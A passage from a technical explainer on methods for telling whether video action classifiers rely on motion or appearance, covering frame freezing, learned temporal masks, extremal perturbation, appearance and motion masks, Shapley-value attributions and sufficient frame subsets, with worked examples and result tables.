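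| Cut some frames and close the gap | The other frames, in order | Everything at those moments, and the timing | Faster, jerkier movement |

In the disc clip, reversing or shuffling the frames would lower only the trajectory classifier's score, just as freezing them would. Blanking out one or two frames would affect none of the three classifiers.

Shuffling is the hardest change to interpret. In a random order, the disc jumps about 41 pixels between frames on average, instead of 12. A classifier that responds to the amount of movement could change its score because of the larger jumps, even if it ignores frame order. Reversal is a cleaner test of order because it keeps the speed the same. However, it has no effect on actions that look the same in both directions, so a small drop in score after reversal does not show that movement is unimportant.

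Freezing also removes some appearance cues. If a ball first appears in frame 9, a clip frozen at frame 1 has no ball, so even a shape classifier's score falls. It is safer to freeze the clip at each frame in turn, which takes 16 runs for the disc clip, and to report both the highest score and the average. The highest score is a generous estimate of what a single frame can produce, since it is the best of 16 attempts.

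Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) showed in *What Makes a Video a Video* that the side effects of removing motion can greatly inflate estimates of its effect. Using simple removal methods on C3D, an early 3D convolutional network, they estimated the effect of motion at 25% on UCF101 and 15% on Kinetics. They then used two tools designed to avoid artefacts. A generator filled out each clip from a few real frames without knowing the clip's class, and a selector chose which frames to keep. The estimates fell to 6% and 5%, so most of the original effect came from other damage to the clips. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe an old network on two datasets where appearance cues are especially useful.

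### Learning which frames to freeze

Freezing only part of a clip can show when its movement matters, but someone has to choose the part. Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Video Features*, left that choice to an optimiser. Their mask has one number m between 0 and 1 for each frame, and it builds the altered clip from the first frame to the last:

new frame t = (1 − m_t) × old frame t + m_t × new frame (t − 1)

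If m is 1 for frames 5 to 8, all four become copies of frame 4. Values between 0 and 1 blend two frames, like a double exposure. Reversal plays each unbroken run of frames with m above 0.1 backwards in place, so a mask over frames 4 to 8 gives the order 1, 2, 3, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 9 and so on.

The optimiser takes 300 steps to find a mask that makes this loss small:

loss = λ1 × (sum of m) + λ2 × (roughness of m) + class score of the altered clip

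The first term keeps the mask short. The second grows whenever m changes from one frame to the next, which favours a few unbroken runs. The third favours frames where removing motion lowers the class score most. The two λ values set the balance between the terms.

Mänttäri and colleagues trained I3D, a 3D convolutional network, and a ConvLSTM from scratch on Something-Something V2. They first tested both networks on all the validation clips played backwards. I3D's F1 score, which balances missed clips against false alarms, fell from 0.43 to 0.09, and the ConvLSTM's fell from 0.23 to 0.05. On KTH, where the classes are six actions such as walking and clapping, each network's score fell by only 0.06. Both networks therefore depended on frame order where the classes required it.

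The learned masks differ between the networks. The table gives averages over 1,575 clips from eleven Something-Something classes and 863 clips from KTH.

| Measure | I3D | ConvLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Something-Something V2: frames in the mask, of 16 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| Something-Something V2: score when reversed minus score when frozen | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| KTH: frames in the mask, of 32 | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| KTH: score when reversed minus score when frozen | 0.57 | 0.22 |

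I3D's masks are shorter, which suggests it responds to brief events. Freezing the important frames lowered its score much more than reversing them did, but the gap was smaller for the ConvLSTM. Mänttäri and colleagues suggest that I3D compresses time before it makes a prediction, so disrupting one key event can change the result. The ConvLSTM passes information from every moment to its last layer, so the mask has to remove more before the score falls.

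The comparison is not a fair test of the two architectures, though. I3D had 12.5 million parameters and the ConvLSTM 1.3 million, and I3D was more accurate on all eleven classes. The loss also penalises long masks, so the ConvLSTM's masks were often too short to lower its score fully.

Individual clips show why it helps to run both freezing and reversal. For one KTH clip of clapping, I3D's score was 0.999 on the original, 0.999 with the masked frames reversed and 0.026 with them frozen. Reversal alone would have suggested that I3D ignored the motion. In another clip, two objects move away from each other. I3D still gave that class a score of 0.856 with the masked frames reversed, even though the reverse of this action belongs to another class. The unmasked frames presumably still showed the objects moving apart, so reversing part of a clip cannot replace reversing all of it.

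### The seven probes of TemporalLens

Learning a mask requires running the classifier hundreds of times per clip. Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues instead use TemporalLens, their fixed set of seven probes that each alter the clip in one way. Four hide the first part of the clip, every other frame, the last frame, or everything except the last frame. The other three shuffle the frames, copy the previous frame over every third one, or pixelate the middle of the clip.

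They applied the probes to the network described earlier, which stacks the frames as colour channels, and to one that uses 3D convolution. Both networks are detectors, which locate objects in a picture, and their scores are mean average precision. The same probes would work on a classifier's class score. The surgical task is to find and label items such as kidneys and forceps in 12 frames, while the cow task again uses 20 frames.

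| Change | Surgery, stacked | Surgery, 3D | Cow, stacked | Cow, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| First half hidden | 0.798 | 0.845 | 0.337 | 0.540 |
| Every other frame hidden | 0.765 | 0.849 | 0.320 | 0.399 |
| Last frame hidden | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.246 | 0.880 |
| All but the last hidden | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.000 | 0.390 |
| All frames shuffled | 0.781 | 0.813 | 0.483 | 0.560 |
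| All but the last shuffled | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.809 | 0.669 |
| Every third frame a copy | 0.831 | 0.841 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Middle 60% pixelated | 0.867 | 0.850 | 0.943 | 0.372 |

The row with the last frame hidden shows the main result. The correct answers in both tasks refer to that frame. Without it, the stacked network nearly failed, but the 3D network still located the cow's joints well. Their accuracy on full clips was almost the same, so it would not have revealed this difference. Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the 3D network reasons over time.

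There may be a simpler explanation: neighbouring frames in the cow clips are only about a tenth of a second apart, so the 3D network could score well by using the cow's pose in frame 19, without using its movement. Hiding frame 20 and replacing frames 1 to 18 with copies of frame 19 would distinguish between the two explanations, because it keeps the pose but removes the movement.

Shuffling every frame except the last gives better evidence of whether a network relies on frame order. On the cow clips, shuffling lowered the 3D network's score by 0.291 and the stacked network's by 0.144. On the surgical clips, it made almost no difference to either network.

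### Extremal perturbation and STEP

A 16-frame clip has 65,536 possible sets of hidden frames and far more possible sets of hidden pixels. Fixed probes test only a few of these sets. An optimiser can search more widely by following the gradient of the class score with respect to the mask.

For an image, one way to do this is to look for a mask that is small but keeps the score high. The mask is 1 where the picture stays sharp and 0 where blur replaces it. The difficulty is that the result depends on how much weight size gets relative to score. Extremal perturbation, which Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi introduced for images, avoids this trade-off in two steps:

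1. Fix the share of the picture that may stay sharp, and find the mask of that size with the highest score.
2. Repeat this for different sizes, and keep the smallest mask whose score reaches a chosen level.

To control the size, the optimiser sorts the mask values from high to low and compares them with a template of ones followed by zeros. For a picture of four pixels with half of them sharp, the template is (1, 1, 0, 0). The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, so a mask with sorted values (0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0) gets a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0 = 0.14.

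Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, extended the method to video as spatio-temporal extremal perturbation (STEP). STEP limits the mask's total size across the whole clip, so the mask can be larger at important moments than at unimportant ones. It also needs a smoothness constraint, because otherwise the optimiser can find scattered, unrecognisable specks that raise the score, much as adversarial images fool a classifier.

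Li and colleagues average the mask within small ellipsoids, each 11 by 11 positions across and 7 frames long, and apply the sorted penalty to those averages. This favours masks that fill some ellipsoids and leave others empty, which produces connected regions that last for several frames but can still shift with an object. Penalising every change in the mask from one frame to the next would work poorly for moving objects, because it would push the mask towards the same shape in every frame.

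### Why one mask mixes place and time

Suppose STEP keeps the disc sharp in frames 4 and 7 and blurs everything else. It could produce this mask for either a pixel-pattern classifier, which needs a couple of clear views of the checkerboard, or a trajectory classifier, which needs the disc's position at two moments.

Splitting the mask up afterwards would not help. Summing its values within each frame gives a timeline, and summing them across frames gives a picture, but both still measure the effect of blur. A blurred disc still moves around its circle, so the timeline shows when the classifier needs a sharp view, which may not be when it needs movement.

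### One mask for blur and one for copied frames

Vasu and colleagues address this by removing appearance and motion with separate masks. The appearance mask, M_a, has a value for every pixel in every frame and controls blur. The motion mask, M_m, has one value per frame and controls frame copying. The classifier does not change. In the main version of the method, the classifier scores verbs, such as "put down", separately from nouns, such as "plate".

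The altered clip takes two steps. The first blends each frame with a heavily blurred copy:

blended clip = M_a × clip + (1 − M_a) × blurred clip

The second step keeps every frame whose motion value is above 0.5 and replaces each of the others with the nearest kept frame. To choose a source for frame i, the method gives each other frame j a weight:

weight of frame j = exp(−(i − j)² / 8) × (motion value of frame j)

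The copied frame is the one with the largest weight. It comes from the blended clip, so any blur in a kept frame also appears in its copies. Copying whole frames avoids the ghost images that a weighted average would leave.

A hard choice between frames gives the optimiser no gradient to follow. The method therefore makes the hard choice when it builds the clip but uses the gradient of the smooth weights when it updates the masks, a technique called straight-through estimation.

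Both masks are then adjusted together, over 500 steps, to reduce one loss:

loss = −log p(noun) − log p(verb) + λ_A × area(M_a) + λ_M × area(M_m) + λ_S × smoothness + λ_D × separation

- **Prediction.** The two logarithms keep the original noun and verb likely. The noun is the intended target for the appearance mask and the verb for the motion mask.
- **Area.** This penalty uses the same sorted template as STEP but counts only values above it. A mask can be smaller than its limit at no cost, whereas STEP's penalty pushes it to use the full amount.
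- **Smoothness.** This is STEP's ellipsoid constraint, which applies to the appearance mask.
- **Separation.** This is the average of M_a × (1 − M_m) over all pixels. It discourages the appearance mask from marking pixels in frames that the motion mask has discarded, because the classifier never sees them.

### An eight-frame example

In a hypothetical clip, a hand pushes a ball to the right at 10 pixels per frame. The optimiser has converged to the motion values below.

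| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball position in the original | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Motion value | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Frame shown to the classifier | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ball position shown | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Only frames 4 and 7 have values above 0.5. For frame 5, the weight of frame 4 is exp(−1/8) × 0.95 = 0.84 and the weight of frame 7 is exp(−4/8) × 0.90 = 0.55, so frame 5 becomes a copy of frame 4. For frame 6, the weights are 0.58 and 0.79, so frame 6 becomes a copy of frame 7.

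If the noun has a probability of 0.80 on the altered clip and the verb 0.85, the prediction terms are 0.22 + 0.16 = 0.38. If the optimiser also discards frame 7, the classifier receives eight copies of frame 4, the ball stands still, and the verb's probability falls to 0.30. The prediction terms rise to 0.22 + 1.20 = 1.42, so the optimiser keeps frame 7.

With a limit of four frames, the motion mask's area penalty is 0.002, averaged over the eight values. STEP's two-sided penalty would be 0.174, almost all of it for leaving two of the four allowed frames unused. That penalty would push the optimiser to keep two more frames whether or not they were needed to recognise the verb.

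The separation term works in a similar way. If the appearance mask marks a tenth of every frame, the term is 0.070. Clearing the mask from the six discarded frames reduces its coverage of the clip from 10% to 2.5% and lowers the term to 0.002, without changing the classifier's input.

The example also shows that copying frames does not remove all movement. The ball still jumps 30 pixels to the right between the fifth and sixth frames, so the classifier can still use its direction. Vasu and colleagues describe copying as reducing the temporal dynamics to zero, but this is true only within each run of copies. A mask removes all movement only if it keeps a single frame.

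### Results on three datasets

Vasu and colleagues tested the method on TimeSformer and on TSM, an image network that shifts some of its features between neighbouring frames. They used EPIC-Kitchens-55, Something-Something V2 and EGTEA Gaze+, a smaller set of similar kitchen videos. For comparison, they added a motion mask to both STEP and extremal perturbation.

In the table, "best rival" is the lower motion deletion AUC of those two methods, which was always extremal perturbation's. "Preserved" is the share of clips whose predicted class stays the same when the classifier is given the frames that the motion mask selected. "Changed" is the share whose predicted class changes when the classifier is given the opposite selection.

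| Dataset and network | Motion deletion AUC | Best rival | Frames kept | Preserved | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens-55, TSM | 0.21 | 0.50 | 24.5% | 98% | 62% |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55, TimeSformer | 0.25 | 0.37 | 27.6% | 96% | 29% |
| EGTEA Gaze+, TSM | 0.25 | 0.77 | 37.9% | 99% | 82% |
| EGTEA Gaze+, TimeSformer | 0.35 | 0.67 | 33.6% | 99% | 65% |
| Something-Something V2, TSM | 0.11 | 0.39 | 22.1% | 13% | 62% |
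| Something-Something V2, TimeSformer | 0.32 | 0.47 | 26.2% | 41% | 42% |

On the two kitchen datasets, about two or three frames out of eight were enough to preserve nearly every prediction. Freezing frames in the order given by the mask lowered the verb score much faster than using the masks from competing methods. The competing methods often did better on insertion AUC, which tends to favour larger masks.

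The appearance masks were small too, covering 10.3% of all pixels for TSM on EPIC-Kitchens-55, compared with 50.4% for extremal perturbation. Part of that gap comes from the separation term. If the mask lies entirely within the 24.5% of frames that remain, it covers about 42% of each one on average, so it keeps a much smaller share of the frames than of the area within them.

The result is much weaker on Something-Something V2, the dataset where motion matters most. TSM's motion deletion AUC of 0.11 is the lowest in the table, but the selected frames preserved only 13% of its predictions. A mask can get a low deletion AUC by selecting frames that never supported the prediction. In an extreme case, when Vasu and colleagues lowered the weight of the separation term on this dataset, the AUC fell to 0.026 because the motion mask had collapsed.

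#### Optical flow as a substitute for the verb

Classes in Something-Something V2, such as "pushing something from left to right", do not come with separate verb and noun scores. The method uses the single class score instead and adds a term for optical flow:

flow term = 1 − (cosine similarity between the motion mask and the amount of flow in each frame)

This term steers the mask towards frames with more movement, whether or not the classifier uses them. On 50 clips with TSM, the correlation between the mask and the flow was 0.37 with the term and −0.21 without it. The term also raised the share of frames kept from 37.7% to 67.1%, and the share of predictions preserved from 17.5% to 46.5%. The mask on this dataset therefore reflects the experimenter's assumption about motion as well as the classifier's behaviour.

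#### Leaks between the two masks

Separate verb and noun scores do not fully separate the masks either. The loss adds the two scores, so each can influence both masks. Vasu and colleagues measured this on 200 EGTEA clips with TSM by dividing the strength of the unintended influence by the strength of the intended one. The median ratio was 0.85 for the appearance mask and 1.23 for the motion mask, so in a typical clip the noun score influenced the motion mask slightly more than the verb score did.

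Keeping the two scores separate still helped a little. When Vasu and colleagues replaced them with one blended score on 50 EGTEA clips, the motion deletion AUC rose from 0.234 to 0.285 and the appearance deletion AUC from 0.128 to 0.152. Most of the separation between motion and appearance thus seems to come from using blur for one mask and copied frames for the other.

A verb is also an imperfect stand-in for motion, because a classifier may recognise an action from its setting. The method can help find such cases.

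### The "wash" audit

Vasu and colleagues grouped 200 EGTEA clips by the verb that TSM predicted, then looked for verbs with high confidence but few kept frames. "Wash" ranked first: its motion masks kept an average of 0.8 of 8 frames, while the classifier's confidence in the verb was about 90%. "Cut" ranked second, with 1.4 frames and 85%. A classifier that needs at most one frame to recognise washing may be relying on the sink or the running water.

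The evidence for this is weak. Only five clips had the label "wash", and an average of 0.8 means that at least one of them kept no frames. The method's formulas do not guarantee a still clip in that case. If all the motion values are about equally low, each frame stays as it is or becomes a copy of a close neighbour, and much of the movement remains. It is also unclear whether the 90% refers to the altered clips or the originals. If it refers to the originals, it measures only the classifier's confidence before the clips were altered.

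Vasu and colleagues therefore suggest that the classifier may rely on a shortcut for "wash". They propose testing this directly by freezing each clip at the frame whose appearance is most important, but they don't report a result. If the score for "wash" barely changes, the classifier does not need the washing movement. The test takes one extra run per clip, or eight if the clip is frozen at each frame in turn.

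### Important frames are not yet a path

A motion mask identifies moments, but a frame can matter either because it shows a change in position or because it offers a view that no other frame has. Replacing the frame with a copy of its neighbour removes both the change and the view. In a clip that TSM labels "pour water", the motion mask keeps two frames in which a hand works the tap above a pot. It discards one frame that shows the whole sink and another in which the camera turns away. The kept frames could matter because they show the hand moving, but they also give the clearest view of the hand, tap and pot.

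In the ball example, swapping the two kept frames would help tell these reasons apart. Frame 7 would fill the first five places and frame 4 the last three, so the classifier would receive the same two pictures, but with the ball jumping left instead of right. If the score for a rightward push falls, the classifier uses the direction of the change. If the score stays the same, the two pictures may be enough in either order.

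Even a clear drop would show only that the classifier uses the direction of one jump. A ball that rolled straight from 40 to 70 and one that bounced between the same points would produce identical altered clips. To test whether the classifier uses the path itself, the experimenter has to change the route between the kept frames without changing the ball's appearance.

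## Working out which cue the classifier used from the score changes

A single drop in the class score rarely shows which cue the classifier used, because most changes to a clip affect more than one kind of classifier. The pattern of drops across several changes is more informative. The table gives the ideal response to seven changes to the disc clip, ignoring distribution shift.

| Change to the clip | Trajectory classifier | Shape classifier | Pixel-pattern classifier | Pairs it separates |
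|---|---|---|---|---|
| New outline (checkered square, same path) | holds | falls | holds | Shape from trajectory, shape from pixel pattern |
| New texture (plain white disc, same path) | holds | holds | falls | Pixel pattern from trajectory, pixel pattern from shape |
| Frozen object | falls | holds | holds | Trajectory from shape, trajectory from pixel pattern |
| Changed path (anticlockwise circle) | falls | holds | holds | Trajectory from shape, trajectory from pixel pattern |
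| Object erased with a background fill | falls | falls | falls | None |
| Object covered by a visible moving square | holds | falls | falls | Trajectory from shape, trajectory from pixel pattern |
| Background masked, disc left in view | holds | holds | holds | None |

Two rows, the new outline and the new texture, are enough to tell the three classifiers apart. The shape classifier's score falls only when the outline changes, the pixel-pattern classifier's falls only when the texture changes, and the trajectory classifier's falls in neither case. A classifier that ignores the disc would also show no drop in these rows, so the changed-path row is needed to distinguish it from the trajectory classifier, whose score falls when the path changes. If the new path belongs to another class, as in a conflict clip, that class's score should also rise.

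Freezing the motion and changing the path have the same entries in the table, but freezing also lowers the score of a classifier that responds to movement of any kind, so only a score drop after changing the path is evidence of a trajectory cue.

The two rows that do not distinguish motion cues from appearance cues, erasing the disc and masking the background, are checks. If erasing the disc does not change the score, the classifier does not need the disc. If masking the background lowers the score, either the classifier uses the scene or the masking itself disrupts the classifier.

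Some classifiers fit none of the three columns. One might recognise the disc by its outline or its checkerboard, whichever is present. Its score would hold with a new outline, a new texture, a frozen disc or a changed path, so each test would suggest that the cue it changed is unimportant. The score would drop only if the outline and the checkerboard were removed together, so testing one cue at a time would miss the classifier's reliance on them.

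### The two-by-two test

A more systematic test crosses two changes, one that removes appearance and one that removes motion, and runs the classifier on all four combinations.

| | Motion kept | Motion removed |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance kept | Original clip | Original clip frozen at one frame |
| Appearance removed | Black square that follows the disc | The same black square, standing still |

The black square has an appearance of its own, but it looks the same in every class and so identifies none of them. Both still clips should use the same frame, so that the object's position does not differ between them. The four clips give four scores: f(both), f(motion only), f(appearance only) and f(neither). Three quantities follow directly:

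drop without appearance = f(both) − f(motion only)

drop without motion = f(both) − f(appearance only)

interaction = f(both) − f(motion only) − f(appearance only) + f(neither)

The interaction is positive if the two cues together raise the score by more than the sum of what each adds alone, and negative if they raise it by less.

Shapley values divide the total rise, f(both) − f(neither), between the cues. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to split a payoff among players who earned it together. Starting from the clip with neither cue, the experimenter can restore appearance first and motion second, or the other way round. A cue's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders:

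value of appearance = ½ × [f(both) − f(motion only)] + ½ × [f(appearance only) − f(neither)]

value of motion = ½ × [f(both) − f(appearance only)] + ½ × [f(motion only) − f(neither)]

Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a logit of 6.0 with both cues, 4.5 with motion only, 1.0 with appearance only and 0.5 with neither. Removing appearance lowers the logit by 1.5, and removing motion lowers it by 5.0. The interaction is 6.0 − 4.5 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.0. The Shapley value is ½ × (1.5 + 0.5) = 1.0 for appearance and ½ × (5.0 + 4.0) = 4.5 for motion, so this classifier depends mainly on motion. The Shapley values add up to 5.5, the whole rise from 0.5 to 6.0. The two drops add up to 6.5 because they count the interaction twice, while each Shapley value includes half of it.

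*SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) used these formulas to study models that combine two inputs, with accuracy over a dataset as the score. One task was to decide how two sentences relate, which requires both sentences. A model that merged them at the start had an interaction score of 42.5 and an accuracy of 82.5%, while a model that merged them only at the last step had an interaction score of 10.6 and an accuracy of 69.8%. On tweets with pictures, where the text alone was nearly enough, the interaction score was about 1 or less for every model. The interaction score therefore reflected differences in how models combined their inputs, although none of these tests involved motion.

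The clip with neither cue is the least natural of the four. If its still square raises the logit by 1.0, the interaction rises by 1.0 and both Shapley values fall by 0.5, but the single drops stay the same. Hu and colleagues avoided blank inputs for this case because the resulting prediction depends on chance factors in training, such as the network's starting weights. They instead used the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. Logits have no such substitute, so it is safer to average f(neither) over several clips, each with the still square in a different place.

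In a video test, a high f(neither) would suggest that the background, or a general preference for the class, accounts for most of the score. *SHAPE* found a similar pattern in one of its datasets, where always answering "positive" was right 71% of the time and the full models reached only about 80%. That left only about nine percentage points of accuracy to divide between the inputs.

All four scores also have to come from the same trained classifier. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) instead trains a separate predictor for each combination of inputs. This measures what a model can learn from the data, which can differ from what an existing classifier uses.

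The choice between logits and probabilities can reverse the sign of the interaction. If the classifier above has one other class, with a logit fixed at 0, its four probabilities are 0.998, 0.989, 0.731 and 0.622. The interaction is about −0.10 in probabilities, compared with +1.0 in logits. The cues appear to overlap only because the probability has almost no room to rise above 0.989.

### When either cue is enough

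Now suppose the logits are 6.0 with both cues, 5.8 with motion only, 5.7 with appearance only and 0.5 with neither. Removing both cues lowers the logit by 5.5, but removing only appearance lowers it by 0.2 and removing only motion lowers it by 0.3, so removing each cue separately would wrongly suggest that neither matters. The interaction is −5.0, and the Shapley values are 2.7 for appearance and 2.8 for motion.

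One-at-a-time occlusion fails here because the remaining cue makes up for the hidden one. Gaya-Morey and colleagues note the same weakness in methods that hide a single region. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the extreme case of two identical inputs, each sufficient alone. Removing one at a time gives both an importance of zero, while their Shapley values are equal and above zero.

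In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) measured this error in time-series forecasting. They gave a network two noisy copies of the signal it needed, along with six irrelevant inputs, and compared the credit each method assigned to the pair with the loss from removing both.

| Correlation between the copies | One-at-a-time removal | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 104% |
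| 0.80 | 42% | 109% |
| 0.20 | 84% | 72% |

Removing the highly correlated copies one at a time gave an estimate of only about half their joint value. The estimate stayed above zero because each copy had its own noise, so having both was somewhat better than having one. At a correlation of 0.20, the results varied so much across ten random seeds that the two methods were indistinguishable.

Shapley values have the opposite weakness. Because they average over orders, they can be the same for classifiers that combine their cues in very different ways, as in the constructed cases below.

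| | Either cue is enough | The cues add up | Both cues are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(both) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| f(motion only) | 5.8 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| f(appearance only) | 5.7 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| f(neither) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop without appearance | 0.2 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Drop without motion | 0.3 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Interaction | −5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Shapley value of appearance | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
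| Shapley value of motion | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The classifiers in the first and last columns have identical Shapley values, but if the scene hides the object's appearance, the first keeps working and the last fails. *MinShap* (2026) notes a related problem in choosing a model's inputs. An input that adds nothing once all the others are known can still have a positive Shapley value, because it adds something when it comes earlier in the order. A positive value for appearance therefore does not show that the classifier needs appearance on the original clip. The single drop shows whether it does, and f(appearance only) shows whether appearance would be enough without motion. It is best to report all four scores, since everything else can be computed from them.

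Splitting appearance into outline and texture gives three cues and eight clips. The Shapley value of the outline is a weighted average of its four contributions, with weights of ⅓ for adding it to a clip with both other cues, ⅙ to a clip with only the path, ⅙ to a clip with only the texture, and ⅓ to a clip with neither. The classifier that recognises the disc by its outline or its checkerboard has a logit of 6 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. The outline's contributions, in the same order, are 0, 6, 0 and 6, so its value is 1 + 2 = 3. The texture's value is also 3, and the path's is 0.

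### Dividing the score among frames

Neighbouring frames are often nearly identical, so redundancy is an even bigger problem when an experimenter hides one frame at a time. Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, addressed it by treating each frame as a player. For every possible order of adding the frames, they consider how much the class score changes when a given frame joins the ones already there:

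value of frame i = average over all orders of [f(earlier frames and i) − f(earlier frames)]

The order applies only to the calculation, and the frames always keep their original sequence in the clip. The values add up to the class score minus a starting score. Price and Damen use the class's share of the training set as the starting score. Frames that are interchangeable in every combination get equal values.

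Most classifiers need a fixed number of frames. Price and Damen built classifiers that accept fewer, so they did not have to fill the gaps with copies. They trained small networks on features from individual frames, one network for each input length from one to eight frames, and combined the networks' outputs across lengths. The combined model both makes the predictions and provides the attributions. As Wijayasingha (2026) objects in *MoCKEFA*, an experimenter who wants to explain an existing fixed-length classifier would have to build a new model and would then be explaining that model instead.

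On Something-Something V2, about four of the eight frames in a typical clip lowered the score of the correct class for TRN, a network that learns relations between frames. Removing four frames chosen by their Shapley values raised its accuracy by 20%, compared with 8% for Grad-CAM and 7% for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a neutral input and the real one. TRN kept its original accuracy even with six of the eight frames removed, so two well-chosen frames can be enough. But the ranking uses the correct label, so these gains would not be available on new, unlabelled clips.

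The important frames also varied by class. For "plugging something into something", the later frames mattered most, because they distinguish the action from plugging something in and pulling it right out again. For "moving something and something away from each other", the early frames contributed most. Subtracting a frame's value for one class from its value for another shows which of the two classes the frame favours. In one misclassified clip, frames of a rolling battery supported the correct class, while the opening frames supported "pulling something from left to right".

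For 16-frame clips, Price and Damen found that sampling fewer than 19% of the possible subsets gave values that had a 0.99 correlation with the exact ones.

Even exact frame values do not show which cue a classifier used. Suppose a pixel-pattern classifier needs any one frame of the disc clip, and a trajectory classifier needs any three, which is enough to tell clockwise from anticlockwise. The 16 frames are interchangeable for both classifiers, so each frame gets one sixteenth of the total. The classifiers differ in how many frames they need, which the frame values do not show.

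### Grouping redundant frames

When many near-identical frames share the credit for one event, each gets a small value and the event can look unimportant. Price and Damen acknowledge that their method treats similar frames independently. *MoCKEFA* tries to solve this by grouping the frames before dividing the score:

1. Replace frames 1 and 2 with whichever of the two changes the classifier's output less.
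2. Extend the group to frame 3, keeping the better of the current frame and the new one, and continue until the change passes a threshold.
3. Start the next group at the following frame, with the rest of the clip restored to its original state.
4. Calculate Shapley values for the groups, filling removed groups with copies of neighbouring frames.

In one of Wijayasingha's examples, a 16-frame clip reduces to five groups, which cuts the number of subsets from 65,536 to 32.

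Step 3 reintroduces the weakness of one-at-a-time tests because it forms each group while the rest of the clip is still moving. A classifier that can detect the disc's direction from any part of the circle may tolerate a long freeze in each part separately, but freezing every group at once could remove the direction altogether. Wijayasingha notes that the threshold does not directly control the quality of the final clip, which has to be measured afterwards. An experimenter should therefore compare the class score on the fully grouped clip with the original score before interpreting any of the values.

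### Sufficient frame subsets

A different approach is to look for the fewest frames that preserve the prediction. Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, calls a set of frames sufficient if

(p with all frames − p with only these frames) / p with all frames ≤ τ

where p is the probability of the chosen class and τ is usually 0.1. The search removes frames one by one, each time choosing the frame whose loss leaves the probability highest. It then restores them in reverse order until the condition holds. After finding one subset, it hides those frames and searches the rest for another, so a clip can have several subsets with no frames in common. Copies of the nearest earlier frame fill the gaps. Ranking 16 frames takes 16 + 15 + … + 2 = 135 runs.

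If a subset of one frame is sufficient, the filled clip is still, so the classifier can make its prediction without motion. MC3-18, a convolutional network trained on UCF101, needed an average of 1.1 of 16 frames, and its accuracy was 84% with the subsets and 85% with full clips. R3D-18 needed 3.4 frames on the same dataset. On Something-Something V2, TimeSformer needed 2.8 of its 8 frames.

Wijayasingha concludes that UCF101 generally requires fewer frames than Something-Something V2. The evidence is mixed. R3D-18 needed more frames on UCF101 than TimeSformer did on Something-Something V2, though they made up a smaller share of the clip. The figures for V-JEPA 2, the other network tested on Something-Something V2, match those for R3D-18 at all six thresholds, which looks like a copying error.

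A one-frame subset corresponds to a high f(appearance only), like the 5.7 in the redundant case, but the classifier may still use motion, because f(motion only) could be just as high. A subset of two or more frames is as ambiguous as the frames that a motion mask keeps, because the separate views may be enough without the motion between them.

The condition can be lenient for confident predictions. With two classes and the other logit fixed at 0, a logit of 6.0 gives a probability of 0.998. A 10% loss allows the probability to fall to 0.898, which is a logit of 2.2. A subset can therefore count as sufficient even when the logit falls by well over half.

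The subsets help explain errors. V-JEPA 2 labelled a clip of someone pretending to put an object into a backpack as "stuffing something into something". The subsets for that label came mainly from the early part of the clip. A subset for the correct label included a later frame in which the person takes the object out again. Showing the network only that subset raised the probability of the correct label from 0.09 to 0.91. The network could classify the clip correctly from this evidence, but gave it too little weight in the full clip.

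In Wijayasingha's tests, the backward search had a higher insertion AUC than every competing ranking, while Shapley values did no better than random order. For R3D-18, the search scored 0.699, Shapley values 0.555 and random order 0.556. The search had an advantage in this comparison because it chooses frames by the same probability that insertion AUC measures. The Shapley values were also sampled estimates based on filled clips, so the result does not contradict the findings of Price and Damen, who used a different model and no fill.

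V-JEPA 2 averaged 3.6 separate subsets per clip and was 67% accurate, while TimeSformer averaged 1.9 and was 48% accurate. Wijayasingha suggests that access to more independent evidence makes a network more robust. But V-JEPA 2 received 16 frames and TimeSformer 8, and a longer input has room for more separate subsets.

### Reporting a verdict over many clips

A claim about a classifier needs results from many clips, and averages over all of them can mislead. For each clip, it helps to convert the four scores into the share of the total rise that each cue preserves alone:

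share for motion = [f(motion only) − f(neither)] / [f(both) − f(neither)]

The share for appearance uses f(appearance only) instead. In the earlier example, where the classifier relied mainly on motion, the shares are 4.0 / 5.5 = 0.73 for motion and 0.5 / 5.5 = 0.09 for appearance. In the redundant case, they are 0.96 and 0.95.

The experimenter should choose cut-offs before running the test. For example, a cue might count as sufficient if the whole 95% interval for its share is above 0.7, insufficient if the whole interval is below 0.3, and undetermined otherwise. The following results are invented.

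| Class | Motion only (95% interval) | Appearance only (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing left to right | 0.81 (0.76–0.86) | 0.12 (0.07–0.17) | Motion |
| Playing the piano | 0.09 (0.04–0.14) | 0.93 (0.90–0.96) | Appearance |
| Swinging | 0.84 (0.78–0.89) | 0.88 (0.83–0.92) | Either is enough |
| Opening a drawer | 0.52 (0.38–0.66) | 0.35 (0.24–0.47) | Undetermined |

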